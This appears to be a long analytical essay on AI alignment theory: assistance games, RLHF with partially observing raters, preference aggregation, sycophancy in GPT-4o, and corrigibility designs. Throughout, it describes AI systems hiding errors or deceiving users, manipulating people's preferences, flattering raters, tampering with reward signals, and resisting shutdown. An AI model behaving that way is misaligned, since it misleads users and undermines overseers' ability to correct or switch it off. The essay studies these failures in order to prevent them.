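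If a learner knew exactly what the raters believed, it could work out the value of every outcome in the example with the detailed log, apart from a constant that doesn't affect decisions. It couldn't do this in the example with hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide an error. The ratings therefore reveal only an average of the two cases. A reward function with a huge bonus for succeeding while ready to hide errors would fit the ratings perfectly.

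In four tests with simulated raters, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The learner given the raters' beliefs found it three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth test, it still hid errors. Lang and colleagues also prove that small mistakes about the raters' beliefs lead only to small mistakes about value, provided the ratings would determine the values if the beliefs were known exactly.

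### Hiding information for the person's benefit

An assistance game rewards the assistant for what the person values, not for how the log looks. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows how this changes the assistant's incentives. In one example, an assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no log by default, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, for a reward of 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation has succeeded. The average reward is then 0.5, so the best assistant reveals its own failures.

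Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to hide anything from its user if she has seen everything it has and plays her part of the best pair of policies. When either condition fails, they find three reasons for an assistant that fully shares the user's goals to interfere with what she sees. By interference they mean choosing an action that gives her less information than another action with the same effects on the world.

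One reason for an assistant to hide information from a user is to convey something it has no other way to tell her. For example, she may be choosing from a list of five versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which two work with her other software. If she picks at random from the full list, she succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, she always succeeds. She benefits even if she doesn't know about the filter, and if she does know, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one.

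An assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. For example, a user has to choose between two computers, both with ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look as if it has graphics processors, so that her choice will reveal a strong preference the assistant can use when scheduling her later jobs. It deceives her for her benefit, but it wouldn't need to if she could state her preferences directly, or if she were willing to use her choice as a signal instead of picking the computer she likes better.

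The remaining reason comes from human error. A user has to choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 points with equal probability. A full manual would tell her which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary would tell her only which is better. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she gets 3.93 points on average with the summary, because she acts on the expected gap of 4 points. With the manual, she gets 3.86 on average, because she picks the wrong setting 27 per cent of the time when she knows that only 1 point is at stake.

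This last result depends heavily on the noisy-choice formula. A person who has read which setting is better may well choose it even when little is at stake, and then the assistant gains nothing by withholding the manual. A false model of humans can thus give a well-meaning assistant a reason to keep people uninformed. Garber and colleagues similarly found that a well-meaning assistant may have a reason to bypass the off switch.

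Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant and a user who can tell each other everything without spending time or effort never need interference to do as well as possible. They doubt that this removes the problem in practice, because messages take time and people and machines will sometimes misunderstand each other. Anyone checking the assistant would also struggle to tell useful filtering from manipulation. Seeing that it removed three items from a list isn't enough to judge without knowing what information it had and what its objective was.

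### Preferences that the machine changes

An assistance game keeps θ fixed, so a machine in the game can mislead a person but cannot change what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), where the AI's actions can affect which reward function a person has at each step.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first showing is worth −100 points to him because he hates it, but it turns him into a believer, and each later showing is worth 100. An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points over three steps, more than it gets by leaving him alone, so it makes him a believer even though the original Bob never wanted that.

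Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count. All of them have problems.

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI converts Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Those the person has at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Those the person has at the start | The AI may lock them in, or satisfy them in ways the person later hates |
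| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help the person to develop better ones, and may still have a reason to influence the person |
| Those of each moment, provided the AI doesn't change their course | The AI can often do nothing at all |
| Those of each moment, with the AI planning only one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still use tricks such as clickbait |
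| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to know which set that is |
| Every set the person could have, with none worse served than if the AI did nothing | The AI can often do nothing at all, as in Bob's case |

The fourth rule closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' envelope, which also relies on what would have happened without the machine. The rule protects the learning process but does not always protect the person. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, but never gets round to it. An AI that serves the preferences he would have had without it will push him into poetry. He hates the life, which he values at −10 points per step, but the AI keeps encouraging him. The AI has changed Derek, even though it learned his original ambition correctly and cannot change what it learned.

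A rule against all influence would be too broad, since people use tutors and therapists because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems good. If Bob's −100 were a miserable first week of physiotherapy and the later 100s were a life without back pain, few people would object. The AI can't tell from behaviour alone whether its influence is good in this way, so somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

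### Sycophancy in trained systems

Deployed chatbots already show a form of this problem, called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as tailoring answers "to exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of making the answers better. Carroll and colleagues attribute it to the second rule in their table. Raters judge an answer after they have read it, so the AI gains if the answer wins them over, whether by flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving things out.

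The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, the company realised that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

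The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions, so user approval influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

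In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that this reduces some kinds of influence and makes others worse. A system that plans further ahead can take into account that clickbait will eventually erode users' trust. But it can also benefit from slower changes in what users want, as with Bob, whose conversion benefits the system only from the third step.

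OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment, so the episode doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. Two experiments from 2024, by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, show the connection more directly. Emmons and colleagues cite both as evidence that optimising for human feedback teaches language models to mislead people. Lang and colleagues cite Wen's experiment as an example of deception that emerges when raters have limited time or see only part of what happened.

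Research from 2026 complicates this explanation. The title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) implies that preference data are not to blame for sycophancy, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines when in training it appears. An April 2026 paper in *Nature*, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), reports that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. If so, developers can produce sycophancy without intending to reward agreement.

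Researchers also measure different things under the name "sycophancy". *Pander Score* measures how far a model defers to the user's beliefs, while *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measures excessive praise. Ye and colleagues call sycophancy a "fragmented construct" in the title of their 2026 survey of experts. A model could improve on one measure and get worse on another, so no single score can show whether sycophancy is decreasing.

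Sycophancy may also change the people who supply the ratings. In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* that sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence", in the words of their paper's title (cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, 2026). If users come to depend on a flattering chatbot, its earlier answers partly shape their later approval. Carroll and colleagues model this situation.

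A defender of Russell's proposal can fairly say that none of this counts against it, because systems trained in this way keep no explicit uncertainty about the reward and so don't test it. They resemble the holiday assistant whose reward depends on whatever Maya ends up saying. They behave much as the theory predicts for such a machine, which is evidence of the danger the proposal is meant to address.

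However, reward uncertainty would not have been enough to prevent the problem. Suppose a machine assumes that users value either flattery or accuracy more, by 1 unit, and starts with even odds on which. It also assumes that their choices are noisily rational, with β = 1. If users choose a flattering answer over an accurate one in 60 of 100 comparisons, the machine will become almost certain that they value flattery more, just as the earlier robot mistook a habit of taking the nearest item for a preference. It will then be as sycophantic as a machine trained simply to collect approval.

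To avoid this, the AI's model of humans would have to allow for the possibility that people rate flattery highly even when they would rather have the truth. Ratings alone aren't enough to determine how often that happens, because users who want flattery and users who merely fall for it can give it high ratings equally often.

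## Deciding whose values count, and whether behaviour can reveal them

Most assistance games, including the one that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac studied in 2026, assume that a person knows their reward parameters, θ, from the start and that these never change. If this is false, a machine may ask the right questions, interpret the answers correctly and still have no single reward function to find.

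### People who have not made up their minds

Stuart Armstrong thinks people often haven't settled what they want. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, he describes human values as changeable, manipulable, contradictory and underdefined. On his account, people have clear preferences only within partial models of familiar situations, and somebody has to construct a complete reward function from these preferences.

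In Armstrong's example, an AI asks a man what he really wants. He says money, and when it asks whether he is sure, he says yes. Suppose the AI starts with a 10 per cent probability that money is his ultimate goal and assumes people answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. Each answer multiplies the odds by 19, so they rise from 1:9 to about 40:1, and the AI sets out to maximise his money. But a man who has never distinguished money from what it buys would give the same two answers. An AI that allowed for this would ask how he would feel if he had a fortune, could buy nothing with it and was despised by everyone. Armstrong accepts that this AI may still construct the wrong values from his replies, but it will at least investigate further.

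Questions like this can create values as well as reveal them. Suppose Maya is choosing between three flats. Flat A is the largest, B the cheapest and C the closest to work.

| | Size | Price | Distance to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Suppose Maya compares flats two at a time and picks the one that is better on two of her three criteria, and this leads her to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A machine that asks her about A and B, then about B and C, will infer that A is her favourite. If it asks about B and C, then about C and A, it will infer that her favourite is B. Maya answers honestly every time, but the flat the machine picks for her depends on which comparisons it asks about.

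Defenders of the proposal have dealt with part of this problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* mentions that Chan and colleagues (2019) extended assistance games to people who do not know their own preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this approach still assumes the person has underlying preferences to discover. That assumption suits someone tasting a new dish, but not someone deciding whether to become a parent, because parenthood may change what she values.

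### Comparing Alice with Bob

Suppose that everyone's preferences are settled and the machine has inferred them. A plan would give Alice 10 points and take 6 from Bob, for a total of +4. If the machine doubles every number on Bob's scale, along with his noise level, the new numbers fit his behaviour equally well, but the plan's total becomes −2.

People's choices can't show which scale is right for measuring their preferences. A designer could assume that everyone has the same noise level, but that is itself a way of comparing people. Under that assumption, if Alice picks her favourite dish 95 per cent of the time and Bob picks his 73 per cent of the time, the machine will conclude that Alice's preference is about three times as strong, even though Bob may just have been distracted.

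The designer has to choose a rule, and different rules give different answers.

| Rule | Effect of the plan | Go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Add the inferred numbers | 10 − 6 = 4 | Yes |
| Double Bob's scale, then add | 10 − 12 = −2 | No |
| Give everyone the same distance between worst and best outcome (now 100 points for Alice, 30 for Bob), then add | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | No |
| Help whoever is worst off, if both start at 0 | The lowest score falls from 0 to −6 | No |
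| Help whoever is worst off, if Alice starts at 0 and Bob at 20 | The lowest score rises from 0 to 10 | Yes |

The last two rows differ only in Bob's starting point, which his choices do not reveal either.

Some comparisons between people are still possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that one person's wish to avoid severe illness should clearly outweigh another's wish to avoid the inconvenience of a mask. But they say any such comparison needs a moral justification beyond the preferences themselves.

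In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that narrows the choice of rule. It implies that the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of everybody's, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + ⋯, if three conditions hold. Everybody's preferences and the machine's must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, everyone must have the same beliefs about what will happen, and the machine must prefer one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person she would turn out to be should consider each equally likely. But equal weights mean little until the utility scales are comparable, since doubling Bob's scale has the same effect as doubling his weight.

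Some people want to add a term for equality to this sum. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* rejects this, arguing that intuitions about sharing out good things are a poor guide to sharing out utility and less trustworthy than the axioms. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the axioms because, if two patients need a kidney equally, a sum with equal weights gives the same score to handing it to one of them outright as to tossing a coin, although many people think the coin is fairer.

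If people disagree about the future, the weights change over time. Russell's slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), summarise a result he obtained with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai, in which each person's weight grows in proportion to how well they predict events. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice puts the chance of rain at 80 per cent while Bob puts it at 20. Both can accept the arrangement in advance, because each expects to be right. If it rains, Alice's weight becomes four times Bob's. After ten such days it is about a million times his, although his interests matter no less than they did before.

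### Russell's answer

Russell denies that he wants to choose anyone's values. *Human-Compatible AI*, an article by Gardels in Noema magazine, prints Russell's reply to this criticism with a passage from *Human Compatible*. Russell proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer. This could mean billions of separate models, which he thinks is not too much to ask, since Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles. A machine that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would follow Chinese preferences when its action affected only Chinese people and American preferences when it affected only Americans. An action that affected both would require trade-offs, whoever made the decision.

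This is a good answer to the charge that Russell would impose a single way of life on everyone. But it leaves open how to convert billions of separate scales into a common unit, which the machine needs when two people's interests conflict. Russell also says that survival isn't a moral dilemma, and that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe. That seems right, because almost any reasonable weighting would rank human extinction near the bottom. The choice of weights matters much more for who gets what if humanity survives.

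He accepts one limit on the sum. If someone's religion requires killing you, your right to life wins "every time". Simple addition does not guarantee this. If the victim loses 100,000 points and a million believers gain 1 point each, the total is +900,000. Other people's horror at the killing might or might not reverse the result. To protect the victim every time, designers have to limit the believers' combined weight or make an exception to the sum, and either would be a moral rule they had added themselves.

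A simpler design would serve only the machine's owner. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes Russell's objection that if the owner, Harriet, cares nothing for other people, her loyal robot might steal from online bank accounts for her, and that making her legally liable would only teach it to avoid detection. Hanson disagrees with Russell's rejection of loyal machines and points out that people already serve one another although their objectives are also opaque. The opposite design, which gives everyone equal weight, has a difficulty that Russell's slides call the "Somalia problem". Few customers would buy a household robot that might leave their dinner unmade and go to help people in greater need abroad.

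### Competing for the machine's help

An assistance game with several people also lacks a shared reward. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that maximises the sum of several people's payoffs while each person tries to maximise her own, and warned that people might mislead the robot. Later that year, in a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed how easy it can be to mislead the robot.

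Suppose Alice wants her office at 18 degrees and Bob wants it at 22. Each shows the robot a setting, and it uses the average. If both are honest, the office will be at 20. Bob can get 22 by showing 26 instead, but Alice can respond by showing a lower setting, and Bob a higher one. If the dial runs from 10 to 30, they end up at opposite ends of it, and the office is at 20 again. Bob would also show 30 if he wanted 28, so the robot can't learn from his setting which temperature he wants.

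Fickinger and colleagues prove that, for a widely used class of learning algorithms, people can quickly calculate how best to exaggerate. A better algorithm would not fully solve the problem, because the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that any method under which people never gain by being dishonest must be a lottery over methods that each either allow only two outcomes or let one person choose. Fickinger and colleagues give the real-life example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by feeding it extreme material.

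Their remedy is to learn from choices that have consequences for the people who make them. If Bob has to work for a week at whatever temperature he demonstrates, exaggerating becomes unpleasant. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, and Bob cares *k* times as much about the direct result of his own choice as about what the robot does later. In a single choice, lying loses him at least *k* points and gains him at most M, so he has no reason to lie if *k* is greater than M. Smaller consequences also help. In a vote with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences that made manipulation worthwhile fell from a third to a ninth when voters cared equally about their own choice and the group's.

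The protection is likely to weaken as machines do more of the work, because people's own actions will then determine less of what they get. Even if demonstrations were honest, Alice's scale and Bob's would still have no common unit.

Chatbot developers already combine people's judgements, often without discussing the rule they use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that pooling comparisons from many raters in RLHF amounts to a Borda count, a voting method that scores options by their position in each person's ranking. If three raters slightly prefer a blunt answer and two find it distressing, the blunt answer gets the higher score.

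### Values without a common measure

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects to the idea that even one person has a reward function. An assistance game can represent uncertainty about which reward function a person has, but not about whether she has one. Spizzirri relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the function the machine is trying to estimate does not exist.

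An example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues makes this easier to test. Someone can stay in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She can't say which is better. Suppose she would emigrate half the time if offered the choice repeatedly. Her other choices show that £1,000 is worth 1 unit to her and that her noise level is 1. If the two lives were equally good, an extra £1,000 for emigrating should raise the proportion to 73 per cent. If it stays at half, the reward function that fitted her other choices does not fit this one. The machine in a standard assistance game would have to treat the discrepancy as noise or lower its estimate of how much she cares about money.

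The usual technical answer to conflicting values is to keep several scores, such as one for freedom and one for security, and to reject only options that are worse on every score. Spizzirri replies that the machine must eventually choose one action. It can weigh the scores implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, but asking about every decision does not scale. Preferences about how to settle such conflicts would not help either, because they can also conflict.

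He is right that separate scores only postpone the choice. But Russell wants an uncertain machine to ask, and choices like the emigrant's may be rare enough that a machine could bring each one to the person facing it. Berlin's position is also influential but unproven. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people did have incomplete preferences, but they think a single reward function is often adequate for limited tasks such as shopping or planning a trip, where people are willing to make the trade-offs. They object to using one for an assistant that helps somebody with every part of life over many years.

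The difficulty of comparing Alice with Bob also arises within one person over such a period. Suppose a decision would gain Maya 10 points at age 30 and lose her 6 at age 60. How much she saves shows how much the younger Maya cares about the older one, but the older Maya might disagree with that weighting. A machine could average her preferences across all ages, but somebody would have to choose the weights. Some people change their minds because they have learned something, and a machine can then reasonably follow the better-informed preference, but in other cases neither preference is better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's work on people who adapt their preferences to what is available. A woman whose society has never let women study may not want to, and her behaviour would then give a machine little evidence that her situation could be improved.

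### Reasons and norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong starting point because people construct them from reasons. Suppose Maya refuses a cheap shirt. Her robot can buy her shoes from the same factory if she dislikes the shirt's colour, but it should not if she refused because the factory employs children. She refuses the shirt either way, so a record of her preference alone isn't enough to predict what else she would refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs those standards against one another as far as she can, and then chooses.

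They would also change what the machine aims at. A general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which they think society should decide. It would not assume it knows what its user wants, would help her make hard choices without pretending one option was best, and would refuse to harm others for her. Other systems would follow norms suited to their roles. They note that RLHF already resembles this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than report what they would personally enjoy.

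For conflicts between people, they recommend negotiated norms over maximising the sum of everyone's preferences. In one example, most users would enjoy a chatbot that reproduced copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders might have a veto. People may find it easier to agree on such rules than on a scale for comparing all their preferences. They also doubt that any leading developer has an incentive to build an AI that serves everyone impartially.

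This is a more realistic account of how people with different values live together. It changes what the machine has to learn, but most of the evidence still comes from people. Someone has to decide who takes part in the negotiations and what happens if the negotiations fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would have agreed to, and a machine can infer those norms only from what people do and say. Reward uncertainty could therefore remain useful, but the machine would be uncertain about norms as well as what its user wants.

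### Those who cannot supply the evidence

The third principle takes its evidence from human behaviour, which leaves out animals and people not yet born. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Russell himself asks how to weigh the preferences of future generations. Defenders can reply that these groups still count because living people care about them. Many people dislike cruelty to animals and want their grandchildren to live well, so a machine that serves those people will protect both groups.

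Suppose a farm keeps 1,000 pigs in conditions that cause each a loss of 50 points, or 50,000 in total. Its cheap meat is worth 1 point to each of 10,000 people, but their concern for the pigs subtracts 0.4 points per person, or 4,000 in total. The machine counts only people, so it values the farm at +6,000 and keeps it open. If it counted the pigs directly, and left out people's concern to avoid counting the suffering twice, the value would be −40,000. If it still counted only people, and their concern rose in proportion to the suffering, it would close the farm once the pigs suffered more than two and a half times as much. If people did not care about the pigs, it would never close the farm, however much the pigs suffered.

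Animal welfare researchers measure how heavy a door a hen will push to reach a nest, which is evidence of preference much like a human choice. The proposal considers this evidence only where people care about it, mainly because of a decision about whose preferences count rather than a lack of evidence.

Future people supply no evidence about what they want. Their wants will also depend partly on what machines do now, so a machine could aim to produce a population that is easy to please. The definition of an assistance game adds to the problem by discounting later rewards. If each year's rewards count for 3 per cent less than the previous year's, a loss of 100 points a century from now counts for less than 5.

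Another flaw of counting through concern is that it gives extra weight to people with more friends. If ten friends each care about Alice's welfare a fifth as much as she does, her welfare enters the sum three times, while the welfare of someone without friends enters once. Designers can avoid this by counting only what people want for themselves, but that also removes their concern for pigs and grandchildren, along with the protection it was supposed to provide.

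### Cruel and manipulated preferences

Counting only what people want for themselves would remove most cruel preferences. Without this filter, if 1,000 people each gain 1 point from watching someone suffer and the victim loses 500, the total is higher with the suffering than without it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists the preferences of "evil individuals" as an open problem, along with goods that people value because others have less of them.

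A more selective filter would give no weight to satisfaction that comes from another person's loss. The machine would have to recognise such satisfaction, but someone who enjoys the thought of prisoners suffering and someone who wants to prevent crime may both vote for longer prison sentences. A strict filter would also discount the wish to win a chess match or to get a promotion that a colleague wants.

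Manipulated preferences are hard to identify for a similar reason. Someone persuaded by propaganda may behave exactly like someone persuaded by good arguments. Telling them apart requires knowing how each came to hold the view and which kinds of influence are legitimate.

### What people would want if they knew more

Some researchers think machines should serve the preferences people would have under better conditions. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, it means what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

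| Target | What it could repair | What the machine would have to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences after learning the relevant facts | Choices that rest on ignorance or deception | How each person would react to facts she has not heard |
| Preferences after long reflection | Contradictions and hasty answers | Where her thinking would lead, and whether the order of the arguments matters |
| CEV | Both of these, and conflicts that would disappear with greater understanding | How all of humanity would develop under conditions that have never existed |

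The man who said he wanted money would probably give a better answer after reflection, and people might give up some cruel wishes. Designers can partly test the first target by giving people the facts and seeing whether they change their minds. The others are much harder to test, because nobody can observe a person who has reflected for a thousand years. If two models of reflection both predict how Maya behaves today but disagree about what she would eventually want, we can't tell from her behaviour which is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is far from clear how to put CEV and similar ideals into practice.

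Spizzirri objects to specifying only a good procedure for reflection and letting the values emerge from it, because philosophers disagree about the procedure and behavioural data can't determine which of them is right. Reflection also doesn't remove the need to compare people. Even if everyone were fully informed, Harsanyi's theorem would give a weighted sum of their utilities without setting the weights. CEV avoids this problem only where people's wishes would agree, and nobody knows how often they would.

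Serving an idealised version of a person can also make an AI defer less to the real one. In the earlier hotel example, Rob had reason to book without asking once it expected Alice to be wrong more than 31 per cent of the time. Suppose Rob now serves an idealised Alice and expects the real one to disagree with her on one booking in three, whether or not the idealised Alice would want the booking. Rob will then book without asking, even if the real Alice knows exactly what she wants. The idealised Alice might want Rob to respect the real one's refusals, and people's dislike of being overruled is some evidence for this. But Rob will defer for that reason only if its reward function gives enough weight to being asked.

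## What can be added where human evidence falls short

A machine will keep asking people, whatever else it believes about their values, if its reward function gives enough weight to their being asked. Designers could build in that weight, much as Carey hard-codes shutdown, instead of hoping that the machine infers it from people's behaviour. Defenders of Russell's proposal can object that any built-in rule is another fixed goal, and that designers who forgot the sleeping baby will forget something here too. How serious this objection is depends on what the rule fixes and what happens when it is wrong.

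### Safety objectives ranked above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi first argues that no single reward function can make a machine corrigible in every environment. In the environments he considers, a machine that switches itself off gets 0 reward from then on, while one that tampers with its reward signal gets more than twice the largest genuine reward at every later step. Some catastrophic situations also give a positive reward because the designers specified the reward incorrectly. A machine that maximises its total reward therefore stays on whenever it expects more than 0 reward from doing so, tampers as soon as it can, and enters a catastrophic situation if that leads to enough reward.

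This describes a machine that pursues a signal. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ, which tampering can't change, and an order to shut down is evidence that staying on is worth less than 0. The result therefore doesn't refute Russell's proposal, and it applies better to machines like Carey's faulty one, which cannot treat any order as evidence against its plan.

Nayebi replaces the single reward with five objectives. The example weights below meet his conditions if the smallest side effect the machine can have scores −0.5.

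| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 73 |
| Keep the off switch working | 0 if its chance of working stays the same, down to −1 | 43 |
| Tell the truth | 1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 42 |
| Avoid side effects | 0 if a range of other goals stay as achievable as before, down to −1 | 41 |
| Do the task | From −10 to 10 | 1 |

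The machine multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. If waiting for approval somehow led to a lie, the largest possible side effects and the worst task result, the total would be 73 − 42 − 41 − 10 = −20. Acting at once with complete honesty, no side effects and the best task result would total −73 + 42 + 10 = −21, so the machine would still wait.

Nayebi proves that, in a single decision, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and only then does the task as well as it can. The proof makes no assumption about what people value or how often they err, so the machine still has reason to wait even after it has learned all it can. But his design adds the five objectives into one number. If the machine could tamper with that total, Nayebi's impossibility argument would apply to his own design.

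The drawback is that the machine always asks. When Rob knows that a hotel is worth between 20 and 60 points to Alice and she errs 10 per cent of the time, asking loses 4 points per booking. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, a machine that always asks earns 1 point on average instead of 1.75 if it can't tell the user which code it has. The average rises to 2 if it can tell her, and Nayebi's machine can send messages.

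Approval also doesn't guarantee a good result. In one of Nayebi's examples, a careless overseer approves everything, and each action is worth −2 when stopping would have been worth −1. The machine meets every requirement but still does harm. To rule this out, Nayebi adopts Carey and Everitt's requirements that the overseer be vigilant and that shutdown do no harm on average.

In practice, the machine would have to learn these objectives from data. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation in a single decision is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning. His abstract describes the learning error as mean-squared, but the theorems assume a limit on the error in every possible history. This difference matters because a neural network can be accurate on average but badly wrong in the rare situation where somebody tries to switch the machine off.

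The guarantee also weakens quickly over time. Its conditions require each step's reward to count for less than a third as much as the previous step's, unless designers restrict the rewards in some other way. If each step counts for a tenth as much as the one before, keeping the same guarantee over ten steps requires errors about a billion times smaller than for one step. Attackers might also modify the machine, and Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible modified machine, whether it will ever break the rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

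Weights protect the switch only because the task score has a limit. If the task could earn 200 points and the machine expected a refusal, it would act without waiting. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) removes the need for a limit by making obedience to a shutdown order infinitely more important than any task, so that no number of task points can outweigh it (this is the "non-Archimedean" part). It also makes the value of shutting down depend on what the person has said, so the machine has no reason to stop when she wants it to continue.

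A strict ranking works badly when nothing is certain. The machine would spend an hour checking its radio link if that reduced the chance of missing a shutdown order from two in a billion to one in a billion. It would keep checking as long as any improvement was possible, and might never start the task.

The fixed-goal objection applies here to the definitions. If designers forget about noise when they define side effects, the robot still asks before it grinds the coffee, so many of their mistakes will be harmless. A mistake in the task reward is more serious, because Nayebi's machine chooses from the true, low-impact statements it could make those that lead to the highest task score. If that score is wrong, the machine will choose the statements most likely to get a bad plan approved.

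### Machines with no preference between longer and shorter runs

Ranked objectives have to outweigh the machine's reasons for staying on, whereas Elliott Thornley tries to remove those reasons. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that machines which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. One condition is that their preferences are complete, which roughly means that when a machine is indifferent between two options, a slight improvement to either makes it prefer that one. So if such a machine is indifferent between a short run and a long one, slightly improving the long run gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and slightly improving the short run gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

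People's preferences aren't always complete. Somebody might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training machines to lack a preference in this way between any two runs of different lengths, however good or bad the runs are. The machines would have preferences only between runs of the same length.

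In his example, a machine that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend its first step resisting.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 (90% likely) | 0 (10% likely) |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

A machine that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's machine compares the options separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown produces one more paperclip whether the shutdown comes early or late, so the machine allows it. It ignores the change in the probabilities of early and late shutdown, because that only exchanges runs of one length for runs of another. Thornley compares the machine to a customer getting a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. A customer who has no preference between the flavours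 won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

A competent machine always assigns some probability to each length, whether it allows or resists. Both options therefore mix the same lengths, so the machine can compare them instead of choosing at random. The argument holds however bad the machine's goal is and however certain it is of that goal, so it also covers a machine that has finished learning.

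But this works only if resisting produces fewer paperclips for at least one of the two lengths. If the first step of resisting produced 2 paperclips instead of 0, resisting would be better for both lengths, and Thornley's machine would resist. Carey's machine that can reuse the shutdown button's parts is in this position. The proposal also covers only shutdown. If people try to change a machine's goal without shortening its run, it still has a reason to stop them, so they would have to switch it off and build another.

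Another objection is that a series of trades can exploit gaps in the machine's preferences. Suppose the machine may exchange a long run with 3 paperclips for a short run with 1, and then exchange the short run for a long run with 2. It has no preference against either exchange, but after both it has lost a paperclip. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences lead to strategies that are strictly worse than an available alternative. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) disputes this with theorems, and Thornley replies that the machine can make a plan and stick to it. That blocks the trades, but a machine that has settled on a plan in which nobody presses the button may then act as if it preferred that plan, and defend it.

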